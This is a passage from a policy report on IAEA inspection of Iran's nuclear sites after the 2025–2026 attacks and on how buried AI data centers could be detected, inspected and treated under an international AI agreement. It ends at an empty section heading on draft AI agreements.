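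Within a week the two sides disagreed about what it meant. Grossi signalled that his inspectors would visit Iran's enrichment sites, while Tehran said this would happen only after a final deal, according to News Channel 5's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and on 19 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that the United States had stopped carrying out its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind. According to Tabnak's version of the IAEA's November report, Iran did not admit inspectors to the Tehran Research Reactor or the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, despite the agency's repeated notices of visits. The 2025 attacks had affected neither site.

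### The referral and the November board meeting

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). AFP reported the same vote and called the referral largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions (in Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

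Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, denied any non-compliance and said that what the IAEA board called non-compliance resulted from the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). That can't be true of the board's original finding, which it made before the attacks. His argument is stronger against the board's later complaint that Iran won't account for its declared uranium, because inspectors were still verifying that uranium in June 2025.

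In October Grossi told the Security Council that returning to the Cairo agreement could help solve the practical problems at the bombed sites. On 3 November Iran wrote to the IAEA that Trump's threats had removed the conditions for normal safeguards. In its report of 13 November, the agency encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. Two days later Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said inspectors would not enter the damaged plants until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's account of the board's November meeting.

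At that meeting, on 18 November, Grossi said he could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, in the newsletter Savage Minds, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of obstructing inspections and demanded the inspectors' immediate return.

### What the IAEA no longer knows

IAEA inspectors last saw Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium on 10 June 2025. By the agency's measure, the 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. By the November board meeting, the IAEA had missed about 17 monthly checks in a row. The Straits Times reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms is still at one site, so up to 240 kilograms could be elsewhere.

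The IAEA estimates that the rest of Iran's stock included 184.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% and about six tonnes enriched to 5%. The agency says it can no longer report the size, composition or whereabouts of any of Iran's enriched uranium, and it can't count Iran's centrifuges either.

Continuity of knowledge is hard to rebuild once it is lost. While seals and cameras were in place, inspectors could check that a container was still shut instead of measuring its contents again. If they return, they will have to find and measure everything. If they find only 400 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, the missing 40.9 could be under rubble, have leaked during the bombing, or be in a secret workshop, and the old records would not show which.

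None of this is evidence that Iran has diverted uranium. But the longer the gap lasts, the more time Iran would have had to move or process uranium, and the harder it will be for Iran to prove that it did neither.

### Whether war excuses a state from inspection

The IAEA has replied to Iran that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, though inspection procedures can take account of the state's safety and security. The Western governments take a harder line, and the resolution they drafted for the September board meeting calls on Iran to enter talks "without preconditions".

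Iran's mission argues that Iran's safeguards obligations remain in force but that Iran is, for now, unable to carry them out in the normal way. It claims a right under international law to suspend them but says Iran has not done so. It adds that the safeguards agreement contains no rules for wartime.

International law excuses a state from doing what an outside event has made materially impossible, for as long as the impossibility lasts. That could excuse Iran from giving access to a collapsed tunnel, or to one where unexploded bombs might remain. But Iran has refused much more than this rule would excuse. It could have shown the IAEA the Isfahan enrichment plant's design documents in Tehran, as the agency suggested, and it could estimate its uranium stock from its own records.

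Bushehr also weakens Iran's argument that danger alone makes inspection impossible. Iran reported four attacks on that site in March and April 2026, yet it admitted inspectors in June and again in September. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, so an inspector there is unlikely to find anything that the United States or Israel would want to bomb. This suggests that Iran is really concerned about what inspectors would reveal at the bombed sites, which is a more serious objection than impossibility.

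In June 2026, Gharibabadi objected that nobody could bomb safeguarded facilities, destroy the access inspectors need and then hold the consequences against Iran (The New Indian Express' *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*). This is a good answer to the United States, which demands that Iran open its sites while threatening to bomb them, but a weaker one to the IAEA, which did not bomb them and still has to account for the uranium.

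### Whether declarations or inspections helped the attackers

American, British and French intelligence had identified the Fordow plant before Iran declared it, so the declaration did not reveal the site to the governments that later threatened it. Fordow was a declared site for nearly 16 years before anybody bombed it.

Declaring Fordow revealed little, partly because Iran did it so late. American analysts became confident about the plant only in spring 2009, so they would have learned more from a declaration in 2007.

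The choice of targets in June 2025 also suggests that declaration alone did not make a site a target. Of the 22 facilities Iran had declared, 13 were unaffected, including the research reactor in Tehran. The attackers hit the three enrichment plants whose locations were known, and the plants that supplied or used enriched uranium. Leaving a site undeclared does not protect it either. Israel destroyed an undeclared site in Syria in 2007, and if Iran is right that the Isfahan enrichment plant was attacked, the attackers hit a site that the IAEA still can't locate.

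Inspection findings could also help an attacker decide which plant matters most and whether to attack at all. The IAEA's reports before the war stated how many cascades each plant was running and how far each was enriching uranium. Savage Minds reports that Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its sites to the United States and Israel, but gives no evidence for the accusation.

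Better evidence comes from Iraq, though it concerns a different inspectorate. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes in the 1990s. In January 1999 American officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams. That month the military analyst William Arkin argued in the Washington Post that American and British planners had used intelligence gained through UNSCOM to help choose targets for their December 1998 bombing of Iraq. The case shows that Iran's fear has some basis, but not that the IAEA leaks, because UNSCOM relied far more than the IAEA does on experts and equipment lent by governments.

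That fear is also better founded now than it was for Fordow in 2009. The reward the United States is offering suggests that it lacks information it wants, so an inspector who located the missing uranium might tell Washington something new. Washington might not be able to use the information, though, because much of the uranium is probably in tunnels at Isfahan that American bombs may not be able to reach.

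### What Iraq did after Osirak

Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, was a declared, above-ground site that IAEA inspectors visited. Iranian aircraft attacked the complex in September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War, and Israel destroyed the reactor in June 1981. Israel did not need a declaration to find Osirak, because France had sold the reactor openly. The case is more useful as evidence of how a government behaves after an attack on a declared site.

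Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, because without the French reactor it had to enrich uranium itself. But she found that a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s but did not discover the programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA adopted Modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol largely because of that failure.

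Hal Brands and David Palkki's *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) uses captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam Hussein already hoped before the attack that a nuclear weapon would help Iraq fight Israel. The two findings are compatible, because Saddam may have wanted a bomb all along but organised a secret programme to build one only after Israel bombed the declared reactor. A weapons programme would have needed secrecy at some stage even without the attack, because Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Osirak is reasonable evidence that bombing a declared site can lead a country to hide later work, but it is one case, in a country already at war.

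### Promises not to attack declared sites

Governments have tried to make declaration safer by promising not to attack nuclear sites. The IAEA's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, passed resolutions on this in 1985 and 1990. Under these resolutions, any armed attack on or threat against a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA's statute. Grossi recalled both resolutions on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked Iran, and said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but the United States bombed three Iranian facilities nine days later.

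The resolutions cover only facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes", so a government that believes a plant is meant for weapons can claim that they don't apply. The General Conference also has no practical way to enforce them. When it rejected Israel's credentials in 1982, the year after the Osirak attack, the United States walked out and suspended its participation in the agency for several months. Savage Minds reports that Iran's mission also claims, based on declassified American documents, that Washington threatened to cut the IAEA's budget to stop the agency from suspending Israel.

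India and Pakistan signed a more specific agreement in December 1988. Each promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. The agreement also requires them to exchange the latitude and longitude of their installations every 1 January, which they have done since 1992. It covers enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as power reactors, and applies whether or not an installation is peaceful, so neither country can avoid its promise by alleging that a site is used for weapons.

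Neither country is known to have attacked the other's nuclear sites since then, despite serious fighting in 1999 and 2025. The agreement may be only part of the reason, because both countries have nuclear weapons and each has reason to fear retaliation and fallout drifting across the border. The agreement does not provide for inspections, so neither side can check that the other's list is complete.

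Iran and its adversaries would find this bargain hard to copy. India and Pakistan could each bomb the other's installations, whereas Iran has little hope of reaching a reactor in the United States. Israel and the United States also claim a right to stop Iran from having nuclear weapons, a right that India and Pakistan don't claim against each other. Promising never to attack Iran's enrichment plants would mean giving up the threat they have relied on.

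## Whether buried data centers can be found and inspected

How much a government reveals by declaring a site depends on what other governments could have learned without the declaration. Foreign governments watched Fordow's tunnels for about three years before American analysts were confident of the tunnels' purpose. Members of an agreement to limit AI would have the same problem with any undeclared underground data center, and they would also have to check the declared ones. A large data center should be easier to find than a centrifuge plant because it uses much more electricity, but inspectors would learn less by walking through it.

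### Power and heat

The H100 is an Nvidia data center chip that analysts often use as a unit of computing capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 150 megawatts, including servers and network equipment, with the chips alone drawing 70.

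A centrifuge plant of Fordow's size needs far less power. Habib estimated 200 kilowatts for 1,000 centrifuges, which comes to 0.6 megawatts for the 3,000 or so that Iran planned at Fordow. This is only a rough guide because Habib assumed Pakistan's P-2 centrifuge, while Iran designed Fordow for a less productive machine.

Working from the energy that enrichment takes gives a lower figure. Bernstein puts gaseous diffusion at about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, and centrifuges at about a tenth of that. *Another Dirac* (2010) puts the practical output of Iran's centrifuges at no more than about 2.5 units a year. At that rate, 3,000 of them would use 1.8 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 0.2 megawatts. (Poor performance would not reduce this much. As *SWU for You and Me* (2009) explains, most of the energy goes into keeping the centrifuge turning.)

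*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s fit in about 2,000 square metres. The table's floor areas scale up this figure and Habib's. Its household comparison follows Scher and Thiergart, who equate 6 megawatts with about 5,500 American homes.

| | Centrifuge plant of Fordow's size | Data center with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.2 to 0.6 megawatts | About 130 megawatts |
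| American homes using as much electricity | 200 to 550 | About 120,000 |
| Floor space | About 1,500 square metres | About 20,000 square metres |
| Cooling water per second, if it warms by 10°C | 5 to 14 litres | About 3,100 litres |

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb 130 megawatts for long, so the heat has to leave the mountain in water or air. Depth therefore hides the chips and halls much better than it hides the power supply and cooling. The power supply and cooling are also the easiest parts for an attacker to reach, so a mountain would probably protect a working data center less well than a working centrifuge plant.

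Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about 5,000 watts per square metre, more than ten times Habib's figure for a centrifuge plant but half the 10,000 that Wood and colleagues give for older gaseous-diffusion plants. Bernstein considered diffusion plants good candidates for monitoring by thermal satellite imagery because they were enormous and hot. A large data center on the surface might be a reasonable candidate too, but an underground one would have no warm roof, so a thermal sensor would have to detect where the heat came out.

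### Construction, supply and removal

The amount of digging would reveal less, because a data center with 10,000 H100s needs only slightly more floor space than a centrifuge plant the size of Fordow, although it draws at least 17 times as much power. Analysts who saw a tunnel entrance and a heap of rock could not tell whether a government was building a data center, a centrifuge plant, or something else.

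Data centers need frequent repairs. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many common repairs, such as cleaning or reseating a network connector, have to be done by someone on site. A buried data center that trained large models would have staff and spare parts going in and out regularly.

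AI chips are easier to track than centrifuges. Iran makes centrifuges in its own workshops, and since 2021 the IAEA has not known how many Iran has. A foreign government can look for purchases of special materials such as maraging steel, which *Uranium Signatures* lists among the clues to a secret programme, but a state with its own industry may buy little abroad. Advanced AI chips depend on a handful of firms. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. They judge that nobody could make frontier AI chips in a secret factory today.

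Tracking new chips does not locate existing ones. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten data centers of 100,000 chips each. Identifying a chip's owner also doesn't establish where the chip is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centers covers only about 15% of the chips.

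An operator who expected a visit could also remove the chips, which would leave nothing comparable to the traces of uranium that inspectors found at Iran's Kalaye workshop. Empty racks, transformers and cooling pipes would show that somebody had built a hall for computing, but not how many chips it had held or what they had been used for. The 24-day delay that the 2015 deal allowed in a dispute over access would therefore hinder an inspection of a data center much more than an inspection of a site that had handled uranium.

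### The same computing on less power

Size will be less help in finding a data center with a given amount of computing as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an Epoch AI estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 in three years, and the work of 100,000 H100s would need about 32 megawatts instead of 130.

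The estimate dates from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for chips released since. The result is fairly sensitive to it. An improvement of 1.4 times a year would reduce the requirement to 47 megawatts after three years, and 1.8 times a year would reduce it to 22. Even 22 megawatts is far more than a centrifuge plant uses. At 1.6 times a year, the requirement would take about five and a half years to fall to 10 megawatts, the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite detection starts to fail.

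Better training methods matter more. Scher and Thiergart cite a second estimate, that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls about threefold each year. If both trends held, a training run that needs 130 megawatts today would need less than 10 megawatts after about 20 months and about 1.2 megawatts after three years, only twice the higher estimate for Fordow. This calculation multiplies two uncertain rates, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

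The most capable models would probably still need large sites, because developers tend to use these savings to do more computing. Teague and colleagues allow for up to 200 megawatts for a frontier training cluster in the next few years, since it may use denser hardware. Detection should therefore remain more effective for an agreement that restricts only the largest training runs of the day than for one that tries to keep a particular level of ability permanently out of reach.

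### Finding an undeclared data center

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed the evidence and concluded that satellites can mostly detect data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them. At that size, a row of cooling towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At about 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

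The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. They also say that if a government is concealing a data center, nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the top of that range would be difficult to hide. This more pessimistic conclusion is the relevant one for an undeclared data center inside a mountain.

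Electricity records could narrow the search if the suspected state's utilities cooperated. But a steady load of 10 megawatts does not by itself identify an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of at least that size worldwide. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw large loads around the clock.

#### What satellite images have shown so far

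The best practical evidence about satellite images comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which follows two large surface sites whose locations were already public.

In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The second site is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's estimates of its power use, based on the cooling equipment visible from above, range from about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure is 300. Photographs from an aircraft also showed 35 gas turbines at the site when xAI had been offered permits for 15.

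FAS concludes that the images work well for following construction but poorly for finding data centers that analysts don't already know about. They show nothing of the interior of a finished building. An analyst can sometimes estimate the number of server racks from images of the foundations taken before the roof goes on, but there is no such view of a hall dug out from inside a mountain.

Thermal images might help. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish warm features about 3.5 metres across, whereas the thermal sensor that Bernstein discussed had a resolution of about 90 metres. FAS expects that HotSat-2 would detect heat from data centers, but it suggests this as a research topic and reports no test.

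#### Underground and underwater sites

Scher and Thiergart write that intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction and could use the same methods to look for secret data centers. The sensors might not distinguish a data center from any other tunnel, which was the difficulty at Kumchang-ri. Scher and Thiergart based their survey on published work and conversations with experts, and say they have "low confidence" in most of their estimates of what is feasible. Those estimates also assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

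Scher and Thiergart don't recommend relying on searches for secret data centers. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a search for a single enormous building could miss a violation. They would rather track chips from the factory and also watch for new data centers. That is sound advice for chips not yet made, but for the millions already sold, an agreement would still depend on owners' declarations and on searches.

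Teague and colleagues studied seabed data centers, using engineering estimates for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. They conclude that building one there is technically possible but would be expensive and slow, and that it would be very hard to maintain. Other governments would be most likely to notice it during construction and maintenance, and much less likely to while it was running. They think a government that wanted to cheat would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised one on land. However, they compare these options only briefly at the end of the paper, and they made no similar estimates for a site inside a mountain.

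The best time to watch is while a government is digging, so an agreement that took effect afterward would have to rely more on people.

#### Information from people

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six separate "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance by itself:

- security features built into the chips;
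- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure properties such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less reliable supplement. The last three layers can reveal a site that inspectors have never visited, and they need no new technology. Human sources, for instance, can expose a site early. An exile group named the tunnels near Qom in 2005, before foreign governments began watching them systematically. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three layers is. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

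Their study draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and it had not been through formal peer review when they published it. It concerns the use of thousands of chips for several months, so its conclusions don't extend to much smaller sites. Neither this study nor the others tested their methods on a data center that a government was trying to hide.

### Checking a declared site inside a mountain

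If a government declared a buried data center, inspectors could begin much as they did at Fordow. They would ask for the location, the layout, the number and type of chips, and the capacity of the power supply and cooling, then compare the answers with what the government had built.

Inspectors would first need to know that they had seen every room. The laser scans and seismic sensors that specialists have studied at Onkalo would work as well around a data center, but would be just as likely to miss a cavity sealed before the inspectors arrived.

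Electricity offers an additional check that would have been less useful at Fordow. Scher and Thiergart call it power accounting. Inspectors work out how much power the declared chips should draw and compare that with a meter. Suppose a government declares 50,000 H100s, which should draw about 65 megawatts. A hidden hall with another 10,000 would add 13 megawatts, a difference of a fifth. A hidden hall with 1,000 would add only 2%, which inspectors could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The method also works less well where a site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with other computers. (Nuclear researchers have had a similar idea. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) models how a small rise in an enrichment plant's power use, or in the time between its shipments, could be a sign of diversion.)

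Burial might make monitoring easier, because every cable, pipe and lorry has to pass through a few tunnels. Inspectors would need meters and cameras in fewer places than at a sprawling surface site. Scher and Thiergart suggest continuous joint monitoring of the entrances, modelled on the START nuclear arms treaty, to make sure no chips leave. The inspectors would have to own the meters, or at least be able to tell if anyone had altered them.

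Counting the chips is the simplest part. Inspectors could check chips against the declaration by opening a random sample of servers. If 1% of the servers in a hall did not match, opening 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Scher and Thiergart say ordinary serial numbers are too easy to forge, so the chips would need a more secure form of identification. Between visits, cameras and seals could show whether anybody had added, removed or altered chips, as they did for uranium containers in Iran.

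Access may be a bigger obstacle than inspection technique. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centers on sensitive military sites, because that would make verification much harder. Iran built Fordow beside a Revolutionary Guard depot but still let inspectors in for more than fifteen years.

### What a visit cannot show

A count shows how much computing a site could do, but not what it has done. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, say that inspectors at a centrifuge plant have to verify the declared low-enriched uranium, detect any that is undeclared, and detect highly enriched uranium. A data center raises similar questions about declared, undeclared and prohibited work. At an enrichment plant, however, all three activities leave physical evidence, such as the changed pipes and stray particles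 that inspectors found at Fordow in 2023.

Chips look the same whether they are running a model for customers or training one that the agreement prohibits, and no lasting record of the work remains unless someone has arranged to keep one. An inspector who arrived a week after a prohibited training run might find the right number of chips in the right racks, all being used for something harmless.

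Safeguards specialists have also worried about what an operator could do between inspections. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculate that an operator who reconfigured one-eighth of a large commercial centrifuge plant could produce enough weapons-usable uranium for 17 bombs a month. They recommend instruments that run without an inspector present and raise an alarm quickly. Such instruments would add to the physical evidence at an enrichment plant, but an agreement covering a data center would depend on continuous records because inspectors would have little else to examine.

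#### Accounting for chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart describe what they call compute accounting, a rough counterpart to nuclear material accounting. The operator keeps a record of what the chips did, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The question is then whether the unverified hours would be enough for a violation.

A site running 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 90% of them, 720,000 remain unverified. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the unverified hours could hold up to 2.6 × 10^24 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposed agreements, whose strict limits on a single training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The unverified hours could conceal two training runs at the lowest limit, but only about a quarter of one percent of a run at the highest, although unverified hours from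 many sites and months could add up.

Verifying the other 90% is the hard part. One method is to repeat some of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors rerun the training from one saved copy and check whether they get the next. This takes far less computing than the original training, but it exposes the developer's most valuable secrets, so it would have to happen in a data center that both sides trusted to be secure against leaks. Scher and Thiergart think the rerunning could be ready in one to five years, and a trusted data center in one to six.

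Another approach limits what the chips can do. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with everything outside. The group could still answer users in text, which takes little data to send, but could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

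### What inspectors could use now

Most of the methods for finding data centers and counting what is in them have been used somewhere, though usually not at an AI data center under an international agreement. Methods for checking how the data centers are used are mostly still mainly proposals.

| Method | Where somebody has tried it | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of known data centers | Ajman, Colossus and other large surface sites | Finding unknown or buried sites |
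| Sensors for underground construction | Already in use by intelligence agencies | Telling a data center from another tunnel |
| Laser scans of tunnels | Onkalo | Finding cavities sealed before the first scan |
| Cameras among the servers | Standard practice for operators' own security | Use by foreign inspectors |
| Power accounting | No international inspection described | Accuracy at sites with mixed equipment |
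| Re-running part of the training | Research proposals | Resistance to forged records, and a data center both sides trust |
| Data taps and sensors on chips | Partly existing components | Many devices not yet built or tested against a determined state |
| Security features on chips | Some versions already commonplace | Security against a government that owns the chips |

In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that operators could get around the checks on and beside the chips until researchers made substantial progress. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions for monitored sites as unfinished, but they were more optimistic about the outcome because inspectors can always fall back on having the chips switched off. If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the agreement could require the operator to cut the power, and a meter and a camera would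 be enough to confirm that it is off. This works equally well inside a mountain, provided that the inspectors are already there and the government lets them stay.

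## Whether declaration or depth should define concealed compute

Inspectors can confirm that chips inside a mountain are off only if an agreement gets them to the site, and that depends partly on how the agreement defines concealment. A finding that a government had concealed a data center might justify a short-notice inspection, sanctions or, under some proposals, an attack. Drafters of an AI agreement could choose among three rules:

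- The declaration rule: a buried data center is concealed only if the government has not declared it.
- The depth rule: the agreement forbids burial beyond some depth, or presumes that a deeper site is concealed.
- The inspection rule: a government may bury a data center if it declares the site when it decides to build, gives the exact location and design, and lets inspectors in before anybody installs chips.

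### Honest reasons to dig

The first argument for the declaration rule is that owners with nothing to hide may still build underground because they fear an attack. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf region. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports structural damage, interrupted power, and further damage from water released by the fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The strikes gave cloud companies the same reason to build underground that Iran had when it built Fordow inside a mountain, which was fear of an air raid.

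A few companies already run data centers underground and publicise them to attract customers, so a deep site can evidently be an open one. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes Pionen, a data center about 30 metres below Stockholm in a civil defence bunker from 1943. Its operator, Bahnhof, is converting another wartime bunker, in Gothenburg. In Pennsylvania, the storage company Iron Mountain runs a data center in a former limestone mine. *Corporations dig deeper* (Jones, 2025) puts the mine's data center space at 330,000 square feet, or about 30,700 square metres. At the density assumed earlier for AI data centers, that space could hold roughly 150,000 H100s, but they would need about 200 megawatts, and nothing suggests that the mine holds AI chips on that scale.

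But demand for new bunkers looks weak. The builders Jones interviewed cited no completed projects, and the cheapest combined data center and executive shelter priced by one Kansas firm was $45 million. A computer scientist told her that spreading data over several sites gives good protection for a fraction of the cost. Brookings lists underground construction among measures that are costly and may not reliably protect a data center from repeated drone attacks or the loss of outside power.

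An AI agreement could make it harder to disperse chips, the cheaper alternative to burying them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty text on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft would forbid governments from spreading AI chips over so many sites that inspectors can't monitor them all. This rule is sensible for verification, but it gives an owner who fears bombs more reason to bury the chips.

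The declaration rule would let that owner dig. It is also simple to apply, because inspectors only have to check whether the site is on the government's list.

### Whether anyone could stop a violator

The depth rule instead aims to keep data centers within reach of whoever might have to stop a violation. It applies Barak's "zone of immunity" argument to chips, and some proposals for limiting AI depend on a similar threat of force.

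In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in Time magazine for a moratorium on frontier AI whose signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes this line and discusses Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a later proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Under MAIM, the United States and China would each hold back from dangerous AI development because the other would sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival.

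Burying a project under a mountain threatens this arrangement because it makes the project harder to see and bomb. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement can be stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. To keep it stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend transparency into data centers and building AI infrastructure far from population centers. A limit on depth is a reasonable inference from the conditions for stability, but burial matters only as far as it keeps rivals from seeing or stopping a project.

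How much burial matters also depends on how long a violation takes. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at a realistic but optimistic rate, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. If performance scaled perfectly, 100,000 of them would reach the draft's limit for a single training run, 10^24 operations, in just under three hours. No air force or sanctions committee is likely to react that fast, whether or not the chips are buried. A run of 10^27 operations, the highest proposed limit discussed earlier, would take the same chips nearly four months. Other governments might have time to bomb a surface data center during such a run, but a deeply buried one might survive until the run finished. So the case for the depth rule is stronger in an agreement with a high limit.

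Even then, an attacker could shut down a buried data center through its exposed power supply or cooling, or use forms of sabotage that rock doesn't block. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes an escalation that begins with cyberattacks and model poisoning and reaches the destruction of data centers only in more extreme cases.

To stop a violator, Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters to shut them down permanently. Alternatively, manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their permission. Either method would work at any depth if the owner couldn't disable it. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chip controls that could resist a capable state.

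Critics doubt that deterrence by sabotage would work. MIRI argues that MAIM needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that AI deterrence isn't like nuclear deterrence and that the rules of engagement in a confrontation over AI would be much less clear. If these critics are right, a depth limit would leave data centers exposed to attack in order to preserve a threat that might not deter anyone.

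The threat of attack also gives governments a reason to build data centers underground. Under MAIM, a state acts against projects that it perceives as dangerous, so a government that kept to the agreement would have to leave its data centers open to attack by a rival that mistakenly saw them as a danger. It might accept that risk if the rival promised to do the same, but probably not if the rival kept its own data centers underground or had none that the government could reach.

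### Concealment clauses in arms control treaties

Earlier treaties banned concealment without banning burial. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found seven bans on concealment and ten on interference with national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors that a state uses to check another's compliance. All of these bans were in bilateral treaties.

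Those counts cover only the database, which may miss some treaties. Scher and colleagues find similar language about national technical means in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is multilateral. Still, most such clauses are bilateral, which makes sense. The United States and the Soviet Union both had good satellites, so each gained when the other promised not to hide from its satellites. Most members of a worldwide AI agreement would have no comparable satellites and would be promising to stay visible to a few powerful states.

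The usual wording forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". Missile silos are evidence that this doesn't cover tunnels, although a literal reading might include them because satellites can't see through rock. Both superpowers kept missiles in hardened underground silos while their treaties protected satellite monitoring. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that treats silo-based missiles as comparatively easy to verify, because silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from other structures.

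The comparison with silos is limited because a tunnel entrance gives almost no indication of how many chips are behind it. Each silo has a visible lid and holds one missile, so counting lids gives a good estimate of the number of missiles.

Nuclear test bans show what can happen when governments can't agree on how to check underground activity. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for spying. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests. An AI agreement could hardly copy that solution, because if underground data centers were exempt, anyone could avoid the agreement's limits by building underground.

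### What the draft AI agreements require

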